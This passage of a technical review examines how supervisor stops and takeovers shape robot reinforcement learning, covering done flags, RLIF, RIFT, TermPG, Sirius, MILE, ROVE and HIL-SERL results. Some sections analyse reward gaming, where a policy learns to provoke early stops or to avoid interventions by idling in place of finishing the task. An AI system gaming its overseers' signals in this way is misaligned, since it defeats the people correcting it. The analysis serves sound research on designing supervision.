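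Eight attempts give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 17 percentage points. After 500 attempts there would be 40 such checks, and the standard error would fall to about 8 points. The continued attempts would also restore some of the missing recoveries to the training data. The system could count each continued attempt five times in training to represent those the supervisor cut off. Dangerous attempts would remain unmeasured because nobody could responsibly let them continue.

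A fixed time limit is simpler, because the supervisor doesn't have to predict anything. In their real-robot tests, Ankile and colleagues set the limit at roughly three times the usual length of a successful episode. If an operator stopped an attempt earlier, they counted it as a failure only if the operator had recorded that the robot could not recover. This separates attempts that someone judged hopeless from those that ended for another reason, such as an equipment fault, but it still relies on the operator's judgement. The effect of a stop on learning also depends on whether the critic treats it as a terminal state.

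### Giving up on a whole training run

People also have to decide whether to abandon a training run when the early results are poor. Kuang (2019), in *Performance Dynamics and Termination Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper written with Clement Leung, calculates how often a simple rule would give up on a run that deserved to continue. The rule is to quit as soon as there have been at least as many failures as successes. If the full run would contain k times as many successes as failures, in random order, the probability of quitting early is

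p = 2 / (k + 1)

The formula agrees with the ballot theorem, a classical result about the chance that the winner of an election stays ahead throughout the count. A run with 80 successes and 20 failures has k = 4, so the rule would abandon it 40% of the time. Half of that risk comes from the first attempt, because a failure there ends the run.

Kuang also considers a more forgiving rule that ignores a failure on the first attempt. For the same 100 attempts, this rule lowers the chance of quitting early from 40% to about 28%, averaged over all runs. The paper's formula gives 38%, which understates the improvement because it applies only to runs that begin with a failure.

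The calculation models a learner that applies its own stopping rule, so it doesn't measure how human supervisors behave. It also leaves out learning, because it fixes the number of successes in advance and shuffles their order. A real robot improves with practice, so its failures tend to come first. Applying the same rule would mean giving up on almost any robot that started without a success, including the ones that later became reliable. A sensible person would wait longer, but the formula can't be used to work out how long.

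Ankile and colleagues' simulated nut tasks show how hard it can be to decide whether to stop training. In the easier version, where the peg stayed in one place, RLPD had no successes in the first 80,000 steps but succeeded 84% of the time after 300,000. In the harder version, where the positions of the nut and the peg both varied widely, a robot using the same algorithm practised for a million steps and never succeeded in more than one of 50 test episodes. Its partial progress was misleading too, because after 200,000 steps it could lift the nut in 13 of 50 episodes. At 80,000 steps, or about 67 minutes of simulated robot time, the success rates were almost no help in predicting which robot would learn. Stopping both runs then would have saved nearly 13 hours on the harder task, but it would also have ended the run that later succeeded on the easier one.

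## How the learning algorithm interprets a stop

When a supervisor ends an attempt, the training system has to record whether any reward could still have followed. It records this in the *done* flag, which determines whether the critic's target for the last step includes the value of the next state.

Suppose the supervisor stops the arm just as it reaches a state from which it has a 60% chance of seating the plug 20 steps later. With γ = 0.99, that state is worth 0.60 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.49. The stop earns no reward. If the system records a termination (done = 1), the target for the last step is 0, the same as if the plug had broken. If it records a truncation (done = 0), the target is 0.99 × 0.49, which is still about 0.49. If the supervisor stops half of the attempts that reach this state, recording the stops as terminations roughly halves the value of the step leading to it, which in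 turn lowers the values of earlier steps.

### When each record is right

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) worked out this distinction for episodes that end because time has run out, in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers often cut practice into short episodes so that the robot starts from many different positions. Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat such a cut as a real ending, because the critic's estimates then leave out rewards that the robot could have earned afterwards. They instead keep using the critic's estimate for the last state, which is called *bootstrapping*. With this change, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

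Pardo and colleagues tested only automatic time limits in simulation, but they argue that bootstrapping is valid for any early ending that the task didn't cause. That includes a stop by a supervisor who has lost patience.

Another of their experiments is relevant to systems like HIL-SERL, which keep relearning from stored data. A simulated learner had to cross a grid within 200 steps, with a penalty of 1 per step. When the system recorded time-outs as terminations, a larger store of old steps made learning much worse. When it recorded them as truncations, learning was faster and the size of the store hardly mattered. The researchers attribute this to the learner running out of time in different places as it improves, which makes its old time-outs misleading. A supervisor's stops could go out of date in the same way. If the supervisor stops a clumsy robot at the rim in the first half hour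 and lets it carry on once it has improved, the store will contain conflicting targets for the same position.

A stop should count as termination when no further reward is possible, for example because the plug is already in, has dropped out of reach or is broken. It should also count as termination when the time limit is part of the task. If an insertion after ten seconds is worthless, the critic should predict no reward beyond that point. But the robot then needs the remaining time as an input, because the same camera image predicts more reward with eight seconds left than with one. When Pardo and colleagues gave their simulated hopper this input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance.

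Truncation preserves the critic's estimate but doesn't make it accurate. If the supervisor always stops the robot when the plug jams, the data contain nothing about what happens next (the lost recoveries described earlier), and the critic's estimate has to be extrapolated from similar states. If that estimate is wrongly set at 0.9, every truncated stop passes a value of about 0.89 back to the step before, and the robot learns to seek out the jam. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions and recommend varied starting positions. For the plug, this could mean starting some attempts with it already against the rim.

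The better choice also depends on what the supervisor can see. In the earlier example of 100 attempts, something went wrong in 50, and the robot would have recovered in 30 of these if left alone. Suppose the critic can't tell the recoverable attempts from the hopeless ones. Ignoring the discount, it would learn these chances of success after a mistake:

| Supervisor's stops | True chance | Learned with termination | Learned with truncation |
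|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of the 50, chosen blindly | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| 18 of the 20 hopeless attempts and 6 of the 30 recoverable ones | 60% | 48% | 92% |

Truncation gives exactly the right answer when stops are blind, because the ten attempts that continue are a fair sample. When the supervisor is perceptive, the attempts that continue are mostly the good ones, so truncation makes mistakes look almost harmless. Termination then gives an estimate that is closer to the truth, though still too low.

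### Rewards, costs and the appeal of a stop

If the laboratory deducts 1 point for every step until success, a termination can score better than finishing the task. Over twenty more steps, the robot would lose about 18 points after discounting. If the supervisor stops it after two steps and the system records a termination, it loses only about 2. The robot may therefore learn to do whatever makes the supervisor give up soonest, such as ramming the plug into the rim. Recording a truncation instead removes this incentive if the critic's estimates are sound, because they still include the penalty for the remaining steps.

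A large reward for success also helps. Under the scheme mentioned earlier, which gives 10 points for a success and takes away 0.05 at other steps, another 20 steps lose about 1 point. If the attempt ends after those steps either way, a stop is better than carrying on only when the chance of success is below about 10%, as it may well be early in training.

When rewards are never negative, as with the usual sparse reward, termination is the worst possible outcome. The robot therefore learns to avoid states where the supervisor stops it, even if the stop carries no penalty. This is useful if those states are dangerous. But if the supervisor is too quick to stop the robot at the rim, the robot may learn to avoid the rim, which every insertion has to pass.

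### Using interventions as the reward

Some systems use the supervisor's interventions as the only source of reward. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, and needs no success label. The supervisor may drive the robot for a few steps after intervening, but the algorithm doesn't assume that these actions are good, because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it. When a safety driver brakes just before a collision, the intervention shows that something went wrong earlier, but the car shouldn't learn to copy the hard, late braking.

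In the simulated tests, one policy supplied the supervisor's actions, and a separate value function was used to evaluate the robot's. When the value function scored the supervisor's action above the robot's by more than a margin δ, the supervisor intervened with a high probability, such as 95%. Otherwise the probability was low, such as 5%. In a comparison, interventions came at random times. Performance and the supervisor's skill are scored on the same scale, where 100 equals the performance of a reference expert.

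| Simulated task | Supervisor's own skill | Score when interventions followed poor actions | Score when interventions were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 90 | 88 | 43 |
| | 40 | 81 | 34 |
| | 10 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking on two legs | 110 | 109 | 107 |
| | 70 | 100 | 76 |
| | 20 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 |
| | 40 | 108 | 104 |
| | 15 | 108 | 75 |

A simulated supervisor that could barely walk still trained a robot to walk well, because the judge recognised poor actions. When Luo and colleagues made the judge less accurate, the robots performed worse. But the hopping robot still scored between 75 and 104 with random interventions, which contain no information about the task. Some of the learning must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the supervisor's recorded actions or the small dataset each robot started with.

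The RLIF paper also proves a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the judge's policy, shortfall of the supervisor's own driving) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here the judge's policy is the behaviour the supervisor compares the robot with, and ε measures how often the robot's actions differ from the supervisor's or the judge's. If ε or δ is small, the robot can do about as well as the supervisor's judgement or their driving, whichever is better. At γ = 0.99 the last term is 100δε, so even a modest margin makes the guarantee loose. The proof also assumes that the supervisor applies the same rule in every state.

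Real people supplied the interventions in two further tests. A robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It reached 100% success after 20 minutes of practice, including resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. These results show that RLIF can work with human timing, but Luo and colleagues don't report how many of the operator's interventions were late or unnecessary.

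### Why avoiding every stop may achieve nothing

Under RLIF, any robot that never prompts an intervention gets the best possible score, zero. If a supervisor steps in only when the arm presses too hard, a careful insertion scores zero, but so does hovering above the socket or moving around in a corner.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe this problem mathematically. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with early steps counting for more. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor stops it there. The policy's overall rate of stops is

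I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

where the sum covers all states and actions. If we treat each possible d as a point in space, the points fill a solid with flat sides. Because I(d) is a weighted sum, the policies with the fewest stops lie on one face of that solid, which can be as small as a single corner. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, only one way of behaving remains. If they stop only one bad action in one state, a vast number remain. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the stops are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on this face.

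In the clearest example, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a pad, and an automatic rule stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the stops by keeping the craft off the ground. Its underlying algorithm adds a bonus for randomness, so among the policies that are never stopped it favours varied movement, which is unrelated to landing.

The method that Pronovost and colleagues propose, called RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), uses a *prior policy* to choose among these behaviours. This is an earlier policy that already knows something about the task, usually from copying demonstrations. RIFT maximises the discounted sum of

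−φ(s, a) − ω × (difference between the new policy and the prior policy in state s)

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far apart the two policies' choices are. The weight ω is small (0.001 for the lander), so avoiding a stop usually matters much more than staying close to the prior policy. When several behaviours avoid every stop, RIFT favours the one closest to the prior policy. The prior policy tried to land, so RIFT learned to land too, more slowly.

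The paper proves that the ideal solution to this objective never causes more stops than the prior policy did. That solution isn't guaranteed to succeed more often, because the prior policy might be a poor guide. To test this, the group trained a prior policy only from stops. That policy succeeded in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT didn't meaningfully improve it.

RIFT also coped with a supervisor who was too cautious. The researchers set the speed limit so low that it ruled out some or all of the expert's landings. The craft learned to approach more slowly than in any demonstration, and sometimes circled back for a second try. A robot may therefore be able to work around a consistently mistaken stop if the task can be done another way. It can't do so if the supervisor stops every contact between a plug and the rim, because the plug has to pass the rim to go in.

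### Late, false and missed stops

Pronovost and colleagues simulated all their supervisors. The default supervisor used a policy they had trained on the true reward, and stopped the learner when its action was worse than the best action by more than a set amount. This let them add known errors.

In the first test, the stop came a fixed number of steps after the mistake. RIFT succeeded in at least 99% of attempts at every delay up to 64 steps. RLIF succeeded 62% of the time without a delay, between 27% and 46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and at most 2% with delays of 32 or 64. RLIF's margins of error were wide, so only the drop at the longest delays is clear. On a robot that acts ten times a second, 32 steps is 3.2 seconds, within the two to four seconds that the bowling trainers took to respond. A late stop penalizes whatever the robot is doing at that moment, which may be harmless or even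 the start of a recovery.

The second test added random errors. For false stops, the error rate in the table is the chance of at least one false stop during a successful episode of average length. For missed stops, it is the chance of a miss at each step where the robot should have been stopped. The other figures in the table are success rates.

| Error rate | RIFT, false stops | RLIF, false stops | RIFT, missed stops | RLIF, missed stops |
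|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 66% | 99% | 66% |
| 40% | 97% | 58% | 99% | 58% |
| 80% | 92% | 47% | 99% | 31% |
| 95% | 85% | 38% | 97% | 53% |
| 99% | 61% | 59% | 95% | 20% |

False stops harmed RIFT more than missed stops did because they also cut off the rest of the episode. A missed stop only weakens the average penalty. If 80% of stops are missed, a penalty of 1 becomes 0.2 on average. At the highest rate of false stops, RIFT did no better than RLIF.

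These simulated errors are easier to learn from than many human ones. A supervisor with an independent 80% chance of missing each step will still catch 89% of dangers that last ten steps, but someone who has looked away will probably miss all ten steps. The simulated false stops were also spread evenly across the episode, whereas a real supervisor may keep making them at the same difficult moment.

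Each RIFT experiment also ran for 2.5 million steps, which would take a robot acting ten times a second about 69 hours, not counting resets. HIL-SERL's memory-card run lasted 32,000 steps. RIFT's results therefore don't show that it could overcome such errors in an hour or two of practice.

### Termination can act as a penalty

RIFT records each stop as a truncation. If e is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the basic target is −e + γV(next state), so the stop is penalized but the target still includes the critic's estimate of future reward from the next state. Pronovost and colleagues tested recording stops as terminations on the lander, with the penalty set to zero. The craft learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, even though it started with the prior policy and, with no reward for changing, should have kept to it.

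A terminated episode can't collect any later reward. Even without a task reward or a penalty, the algorithm still had terms for randomness and closeness to the prior policy, so ending an episode early could change the total. The researchers conclude that termination alone can push a policy to avoid stops whatever the consequences. Removing the penalty for a stop doesn't make the stop neutral unless the laboratory also changes the done flag.

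### Stops that build up over time

RLIF blames the last step before an intervention, but a supervisor may stop a robot because of several small mistakes. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this with a hidden cost. Each action adds an amount that the robot can't observe, and the chance of a stop rises with the total C:

stop probability = 1 / (1 + exp(b − C))

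The constant b sets how patient the supervisor is. Suppose b = 8 and each scrape of the plug against the rim adds a cost of 2. The chance of a stop at any step is 0.03% before the first scrape, 1.8% after two, 12% after three and 50% after four. The fourth scrape is much more likely than the first to end the attempt, even though it is no worse. Costs can be negative, so good behaviour can lower the chance of a stop. The researchers call this model a termination Markov decision process.

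Their algorithm, TermPG, estimates the hidden costs and uses them in training:

1. The robot practises, and the system divides each episode into short overlapping sequences of steps. It marks the sequence that ended in a stop as positive and all the others as negative.
2. Three neural networks each learn a cost for every step, so that the total predicts whether a sequence ends in a stop. Steps where nothing happened are useful too, because they show what the supervisor tolerates.
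3. At each step, TermPG uses the lowest of the three estimates. This stops it from avoiding unfamiliar behaviour on thin evidence.
4. The policy receives the estimated total as an extra input, so it can be more careful when the supervisor is close to stopping it.
5. The system reduces the value of future rewards by the chance of a stop. If a stop has a probability of 12% and the future is worth 0.49, the system counts it as 0.88 × 0.49, or about 0.43.

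To test TermPG with human judgements, Tennenholtz and colleagues recorded simulated drivers of varying quality on a five-lane road. Five people watched parts of the recordings and ended the drive when they felt "continual discomfort", an instruction the researchers deliberately left vague. This produced 512 examples of terminations. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the five supervisors, and this model, not the people themselves, stopped the software driver during training.

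The driver earned rewards for overtaking. It scored 4.9 with a standard algorithm that ignored the stops, 7.4 when that algorithm added a fixed penalty for each stop, and 8.3 with TermPG. Each figure is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation of at least 1.3, so TermPG's advantage over the fixed penalty is uncertain. A version of TermPG that also subtracted the estimated cost at each step scored 11.8. The paper's text describes the effect of adding penalties to TermPG as small in this experiment, but its table shows a rise from 8.3 to 11.8.

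The experiment doesn't measure supervisors' errors. If the five people tended to stop safe drives, the model would have learned to stop them too, and TermPG would have learned to drive in ways that avoid those stops.

TermPG also treats a stop as the end of the episode, with no reward afterwards. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding stops and earning reward are compatible aims, because a driver who goes longer without being stopped can collect more reward. That holds in their model, where rewards are never negative, but a penalty for every step could make the two aims conflict. The model also suits a car whose passenger can end any ride. But if a robot will eventually insert plugs with nobody watching, a policy that plans around the supervisor's patience may give up good methods for no reason.

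### Recording why an attempt ended

The right done flag depends on why the supervisor ended the attempt, so the system needs to record the reason. *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does so for a real robot arm that pushes cubes along shelves. The system pauses and requests human help when the policy's internal signals suggest that it is confused. The log distinguishes these requests from controller faults and from safety or operator stops. It also keeps rejected human corrections, although the system doesn't train on them.

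Heo and colleagues train their robot by imitation, without a critic, so these records don't set a done flag. They also didn't test whether separate codes improve learning. Their category for safety and operator stops would be too broad for a critic, because it could combine an imminent collision with a supervisor's loss of patience. For the plug task, a more detailed set of codes might look like this:

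| Why the attempt ended | Done flag | Reward at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| The plug is in | 1 | 1 |
| The plug is broken or out of reach | 1 | 0 |
| The job's own time limit has passed | 1, with the time left as an input | 0 |
| The practice time limit has passed | 0 | 0 |
| The supervisor expected a failure | 0 | 0 |
| The supervisor saw a danger | 0 | A penalty |
| A camera or controller failed | 0, after removing faulty steps | 0 |

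A stop for danger needs a penalty because truncation with no reward does not train the robot to behave differently. A stop for an expected failure is the hardest to code correctly. As the 100-attempt example showed, truncation leads to an overestimate of the robot's chance of success when the supervisor is good at spotting hopeless attempts.

With a separate button for each code, the supervisor would have to choose between them before stopping the robot, perhaps while a plug is about to break. A single stop button would avoid this delay, and the supervisor could add the reason during the reset. The system could hold back the last step until it had the reason, so that the critic never trained on the wrong flag. If a laboratory later finds that its supervisors gave up too early, the codes also let it change how the critic treats those stops and retrain on the same recordings.

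## Takeovers that come too early, too late or too often

A takeover ends the robot's own attempt, as a stop does, but the episode continues under human control and usually succeeds, so the data contain the supervisor's result instead of the robot's. Ankile and colleagues report that, on three real tasks, the robot and its human operator together completed 98% of 1,009 practice episodes. After the last round of training, the best robots working alone completed 76%, 72% and 34% of their test episodes.

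A critic can overestimate the robot's chances when it credits the robot with the supervisor's successes. Suppose the plug is jammed in a position where the robot would succeed 20% of the time and the supervisor every time, in both cases after 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, the position's value is about 0.16 when the robot is in control and 0.82 when the supervisor is. If the supervisor always takes over there, a critic that averages recorded outcomes learns 0.82, so training does little to discourage the robot from jamming the plug.

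HIL-SERL's critic is in principle less prone to this error because it scores actions as well as states, so a high score for the supervisor's push needn't raise the score for the robot's action. But if the supervisor took all the recorded actions from that position, the critic has to extrapolate to the robot's actions and may well overrate them. This could be why the Berkeley group found that long takeovers ending in success inflate the critic's estimates.

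Ankile and colleagues tried to break the link by having their critic treat steps under human control as terminal. On a simulated task, the robot succeeded 92.0% of the time with this change and 91.6% without it, averaged over five training runs each. The critic only chose among actions proposed by a policy trained through imitation, which limited the harm its errors could do. The result may not hold for HIL-SERL, where the policy learns directly from the critic.

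### What early and late takeovers teach

The recording shows the robot's own actions, including whatever went wrong, up to the takeover, and then the supervisor's actions. If the supervisor returns control, the robot's actions resume from a position it might never have reached alone.

A supervisor who takes over too early removes the robot's chance to recover, so the robot loses the same experience as it would after a premature stop. The human's actions may still be useful, because they start from an ordinary position. A late takeover leaves a longer run of mistakes in the data, and the correction starts from a position that a competent robot would avoid. For example, the robot can learn from it how to free a jammed plug but not how to avoid the jam.

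Ankile and colleagues addressed this second problem with what they call *counterfactual demonstrations*. If the robot drops an object on the way to its target, for example, the operator first picks it up and finishes the task, then returns everything to where it was at the start of the episode and demonstrates the whole task without the drop. When the robot needs only a nudge, the operator skips the extra demonstration.

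In a marker-insertion task, robots trained with these demonstrations succeeded 38% of the time after the first round of corrections, compared with 14% for robots trained without them. Each demonstration counted as one episode, so both groups had the same total. After the second round, the rates were 47% with demonstrations and 48% without. In a nut-threading task, the early gap was smaller (34% against 28%). Most of these figures come from 50 test episodes, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but the results fit the idea that late corrections omit something the robot needs early in training.

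### Copying the corrections

HG-DAgger, which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a robot to imitate its supervisor's corrections. A robot that has learned only from demonstrations makes small errors when copying them, and these can take it to a position that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make a bigger error. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot run its current policy and takes over when it goes off track. The system adds the person's actions to the demonstrations and trains the policy to copy both. The corrections therefore cover positions that the robot reaches.

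The method treats everything the supervisor does after taking over as worth copying. It has no reward to distinguish good corrections from bad ones, so the robot also learns hesitations and detours. An unnecessary takeover does less harm if the supervisor drives well, because it provides an extra demonstration, though it takes the supervisor's time.

Luo and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with HIL-SERL on ten of their real-robot tasks. They gave both methods the same number of practice episodes and tried to provide a similar number of takeovers in each. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test, while HG-DAgger averaged 54%, ranging from 2% on the timing belt to 95% on clipping a cable. Luo and colleagues partly blame inconsistent human corrections for HG-DAgger's lower success rate, but they didn't measure the quality of the corrections, and HIL-SERL also learned from success labels.

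HG-DAgger's success rate during practice made its policy look better than it was, because the supervisor kept rescuing the robot. With HIL-SERL, the share of steps under human control fell to zero, so the robot achieved its later practice results without help. While running the system, Luo and colleagues also observed that the policy improved faster when the supervisor made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore, but they did not run a controlled comparison of different takeover habits.

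### Learning from the moment of a takeover

A supervisor also gives information by choosing when to step in. Expert Intervention Learning, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), therefore treats the absence of a takeover as feedback too. Korkmaz and Bıyık explain in *MILE* that the method learns a cost for each action and constrains the costs of actions that the supervisor let pass. This relies on the supervisor noticing bad actions and stepping in. If the supervisor is looking at a phone, the method may treat a bad action as acceptable.

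Even an attentive supervisor takes time to react, which raises the same problem. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes Sirius, a system that allows for this delay. The operator took about two seconds on average to respond to undesired behaviour, or roughly 15 robot actions. Sirius therefore gives the 15 actions before each takeover no weight in training. Human corrections receive half of the total weight, demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions receive the rest.

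Suppose the system has recorded 10,000 steps. The weights would then work out as follows:

| Kind of step | Number recorded | Share of training after weighting | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 1 |
| Human corrections | 1,000 | 50% | 5 |
| Robot actions just before a takeover | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 6,500 | 30% | 0.46 |

Sirius then trains the policy to imitate every step that has a positive weight. If the supervisor takes four seconds to step in instead of two, about 15 bad actions fall outside the excluded period, and the robot copies them at a weight of 0.46. A supervisor who lets the robot stay stuck for ten seconds, as one participant in the navigation study did, would leave about 60 such actions. Taking over too early has a milder effect in Sirius, which discards up to 15 sound actions and puts extra weight on help the robot didn't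 need.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius with real human corrections on two simulated tasks and two real ones. They report that its success rates beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real arms. Performance fell on both simulated tasks when they treated the actions before a takeover as ordinary robot actions, so excluding those actions does seem to help. However, each task had only one operator, and the real-robot results come from one training run per method with 32 test trials. The two-second delay describes that operator, and a laboratory would need to measure the delay for its own operators.

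The takeovers also seem to have been the most informative part of the data. In the two simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues cut the stored data to 500 episodes, discarding those with the least human intervention first. The resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on all the data, which came to more than 3,000 episodes in one task and 1,600 in the other.

A reinforcement-learning method trained on the same recordings did worse, even with a reward of 0.25 for states under human control and a penalty of 0.25 for those just before a takeover. Liu and colleagues suggest that the data made values hard to learn because the operator had rescued every failing episode, which left no failures to compare with the successes.

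MILE replaces Sirius's fixed period with a model of the supervisor's decision. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people take over when they expect their own action to be sufficiently better than the robot's:

probability of a takeover = Φ(Q(s, h) − expected Q(s, r) − c)

Here Q(s, h) is the value of the supervisor's preferred action h in state s. The next term is the average value of the actions r that the supervisor expects from the robot. The constant c represents the effort of taking over, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard normal curve. If c = 1 and the value of the supervisor's action exceeds that average by 2, the probability of a takeover is Φ(1), or 84%. If the two values are equal, it is Φ(−1), or 16%.

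The formula uses what the supervisor expects of the robot because a person usually has to decide whether to take over before seeing what the robot does. If the supervisor distrusts the robot, the expected value is lower and the model predicts more takeovers. This could explain some unnecessary takeovers without treating them as evidence that the robot acted badly.

MILE isn't given the values in the formula, so it assumes that the probability of the supervisor choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. This lets it replace differences in value with differences in log probability. It then trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which also serves as a model of how the supervisor acts, and the other represents what the supervisor expects the robot to do. Both are trained to predict when the takeovers happened, and the policy is also trained to predict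 what the supervisor did during them. Moments without a takeover can therefore change the policy too.

The formula depends only on the current state, but a supervisor may let the robot make a recoverable mistake and wait to see what happens. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limitation. The model also has no term for attention, so it would count a distracted supervisor's silence as evidence that the robot's actions were good enough.

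In the simulated experiments, MILE matched or beat the other methods, including HG-DAgger, Sirius and RLIF, which learns by avoiding interventions. However, the simulated supervisor used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, so these experiments couldn't test what happens when the formula is wrong. In a test with a real person, a robot arm learned to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole, with 80% success after four rounds of three episodes each.

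Korkmaz and Bıyık also had ten people supervise the arm. Their model predicted takeovers better than both a rule that always guessed "no takeover" and a neural network trained on earlier rounds. This is some evidence that the formula describes real behaviour. But each person supervised at most ten episodes in the repeated-training part of the study, so the network had few examples to learn from, and the sessions were too short to test long periods of inattention.

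### Clumsy takeovers on a humanoid robot

Using a SpaceMouse to take over from a robot arm is fairly simple. *ROVE* (2026), a project involving XPENG Robotics, concerns humanoid robots with dexterous hands, which are much harder to take over. The supervisor pauses the robot when they see a likely failure. An operator in a virtual-reality headset then has to match the robot's posture before the supervisor hands over control. The match is never perfect, and the operator has little sense of touch. Even skilled operators may start by pulling the hand back, hesitating or continuing to struggle from a position close to failure.

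The ROVE team calls this the *adaptation stage* and separates it from the recovery that follows. In their experiments, HG-DAgger treated all the human data as expert behaviour, so it copied both stages. It did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, even though it had more human data, and the resulting robots often hesitated.

ROVE uses a critic to decide which behaviour to favour. Its reward deducts 1 point for each step until the task succeeds, and 500 for a failure. A human takeover also brings the 500-point penalty, but ROVE applies it at the end of the adaptation stage instead of at the moment of takeover. Suppose the operator spends 60 steps adapting and another 150 finishing the task. Without discounting, the total future reward is about −710 from the first adaptation step and about −150 from the start of the recovery. If the penalty came at the takeover,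 the total from the first adaptation step would be about −210, almost as good as a real recovery.

To help it use mixed data, the critic gives more weight to better-than-expected outcomes than to worse-than-expected ones, so a few good recoveries can outweigh many poor ones. It also learns from videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands, which show recoveries that the robot rarely achieves. The policy then trains on all the data, with each short sequence of actions labelled positive if it is among the 30% with the largest estimated improvement and negative otherwise. At test time, the system steers the policy towards the positive behaviour.

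Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. In a separate test on the whiteboard, the team compared two positions for the penalty, with the critic looking 50 steps ahead instead of the 16 used for the main results. The robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials (65%) with the penalty after adaptation and in 10 of 20 (50%) with it at the takeover, a difference that could easily be chance.

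ROVE still assumes that a person or an automated method can identify when the operator has begun to make progress. It argues that marking this point too late is safer than marking it too early. A late mark penalises some good recovery steps, but an early one makes hesitation look valuable, and a critic that favours good outcomes can amplify that error.

### Helping a robot that cannot yet succeed

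Skilful corrections can also come at the wrong stage of training. Ankile and colleagues tested this by running HIL-SERL's method in simulation with a human operator. They used the two square-nut tasks described earlier. The algorithm could learn the narrow task, with the peg fixed, without help, but not the broad one, with widely varying positions.

Each row of the table describes one session. The fifth column includes episodes that the operator helped to complete, and the last column gives the result of 50 test episodes run without help at the end of the session.

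| When and how the operator helped | Training steps | Operator hours | Steps under human control | Success in training | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task, frequent takeovers from the start | 0–130,000 | 6.0 | 48% | 37% | 0% |
| Narrow task, mostly short bursts from the start | 0–130,000 | 3.3 | 23% | 13% | 0% |
| Narrow task, long takeovers from the start | 0–90,000 | 2.7 | 51% | 24% | 0% |
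| Narrow task, after the robot had begun to succeed | 150,000–300,000 | 3.1 | 16% | 93% | 94% |
| Broad task, before the robot could succeed | 200,000–500,000 | 7.9 | 45% | 56% | 2% |

None of the first three robots exceeded 8% success in any test, after 91,000 to 131,000 steps and 12 operator hours in total. During training, all 637 episodes without a takeover failed. A robot that practised alone reached 26% success by 130,000 steps.

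Lost practice explains part of this. In the second session, the operator controlled 23% of the steps, which took about 30,000 steps of practice away from the robot. When that robot then continued alone, it first reached 30% success at 200,000 steps, 50,000 later than the robot that had never had help. At 300,000 steps it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 90% for the robot without help. Even if the robot learned nothing from the human steps, lost practice accounts for at most 30,000 steps of the 50,000-step delay. The rest could be due to misleading data or to chance, since there was only one training run of each kind.

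Help was more useful when it began later in training. The group copied the unaided robot at 150,000 steps, when it succeeded 36% of the time, and added the operator. The copy first reached 80% at 210,000 steps, while the unaided robot took 250,000. At 20 steps a second, this saved about 33 minutes of simulated robot time. If the operator's hours were spread evenly over the session, reaching 80% took about 1.2 hours of the operator's time. The final success rates, 94% against 90%, differed by only about one standard error.

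Even in this session, the training record can't show exactly how reliable the robot was, because the operator took over in the attempts that looked likely to fail, and we don't know how those would have ended otherwise. The robot succeeded in 819 of the 856 episodes without a takeover, or 96%, but the operator took over in the other 454. Its unaided success rate over the session would have been 63% if it had failed all of those, and 97% if it had succeeded in all of them.

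On the broad task, the operator took over in 85% to 96% of episodes from 440,000 steps onward, and assisted success rose to 95%. Working alone, the robot peaked at 8% and finished at 2%. A laboratory that watched only the training success rate would have thought the robot was nearly ready. The takeovers helped slightly. The robot did better than a counterpart trained without them in 19 of 30 tests and worse in none, but its average was only 2%.

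The evidence has several weaknesses. Each session had only one training run, and Ankile, who ran the baseline experiments and recorded most of the project's corrections, was probably the main operator. A software fault also made the gripper open or close unexpectedly at the start of some takeovers. It affected the session with frequent takeovers and about the first 62,000 steps of the session with short bursts. The session with long takeovers used the corrected software and still ended at zero, so the fault can't explain the whole result. The group also notes that adding an operator after the first successes can't show whether help would bring those successes sooner.

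### Why HIL-SERL's corrections worked

These results seem to conflict with the HIL-SERL study, which used real robots. Supervisors in that study took over most often at the start, and the robots still learned every task. Robots trained without corrections did much worse on the memory card and car dashboard tasks.

The starting conditions differed between the tasks. In the memory-card task, the robot already held the card, and its hand started within a range of 4 cm. HIL-SERL also measures the hand's movements from wherever it started, so a correction from one starting point can apply to others. In the narrow simulated task, the robot had to grasp the nut first, and the nut could lie at any angle, though its position varied by at most 11.5 cm. In the broad task, the nut could be anywhere in an area of 23 by 51 cm and the peg anywhere in a square with 40 cm sides, so one correction covers a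 much smaller share of the situations the robot will meet.

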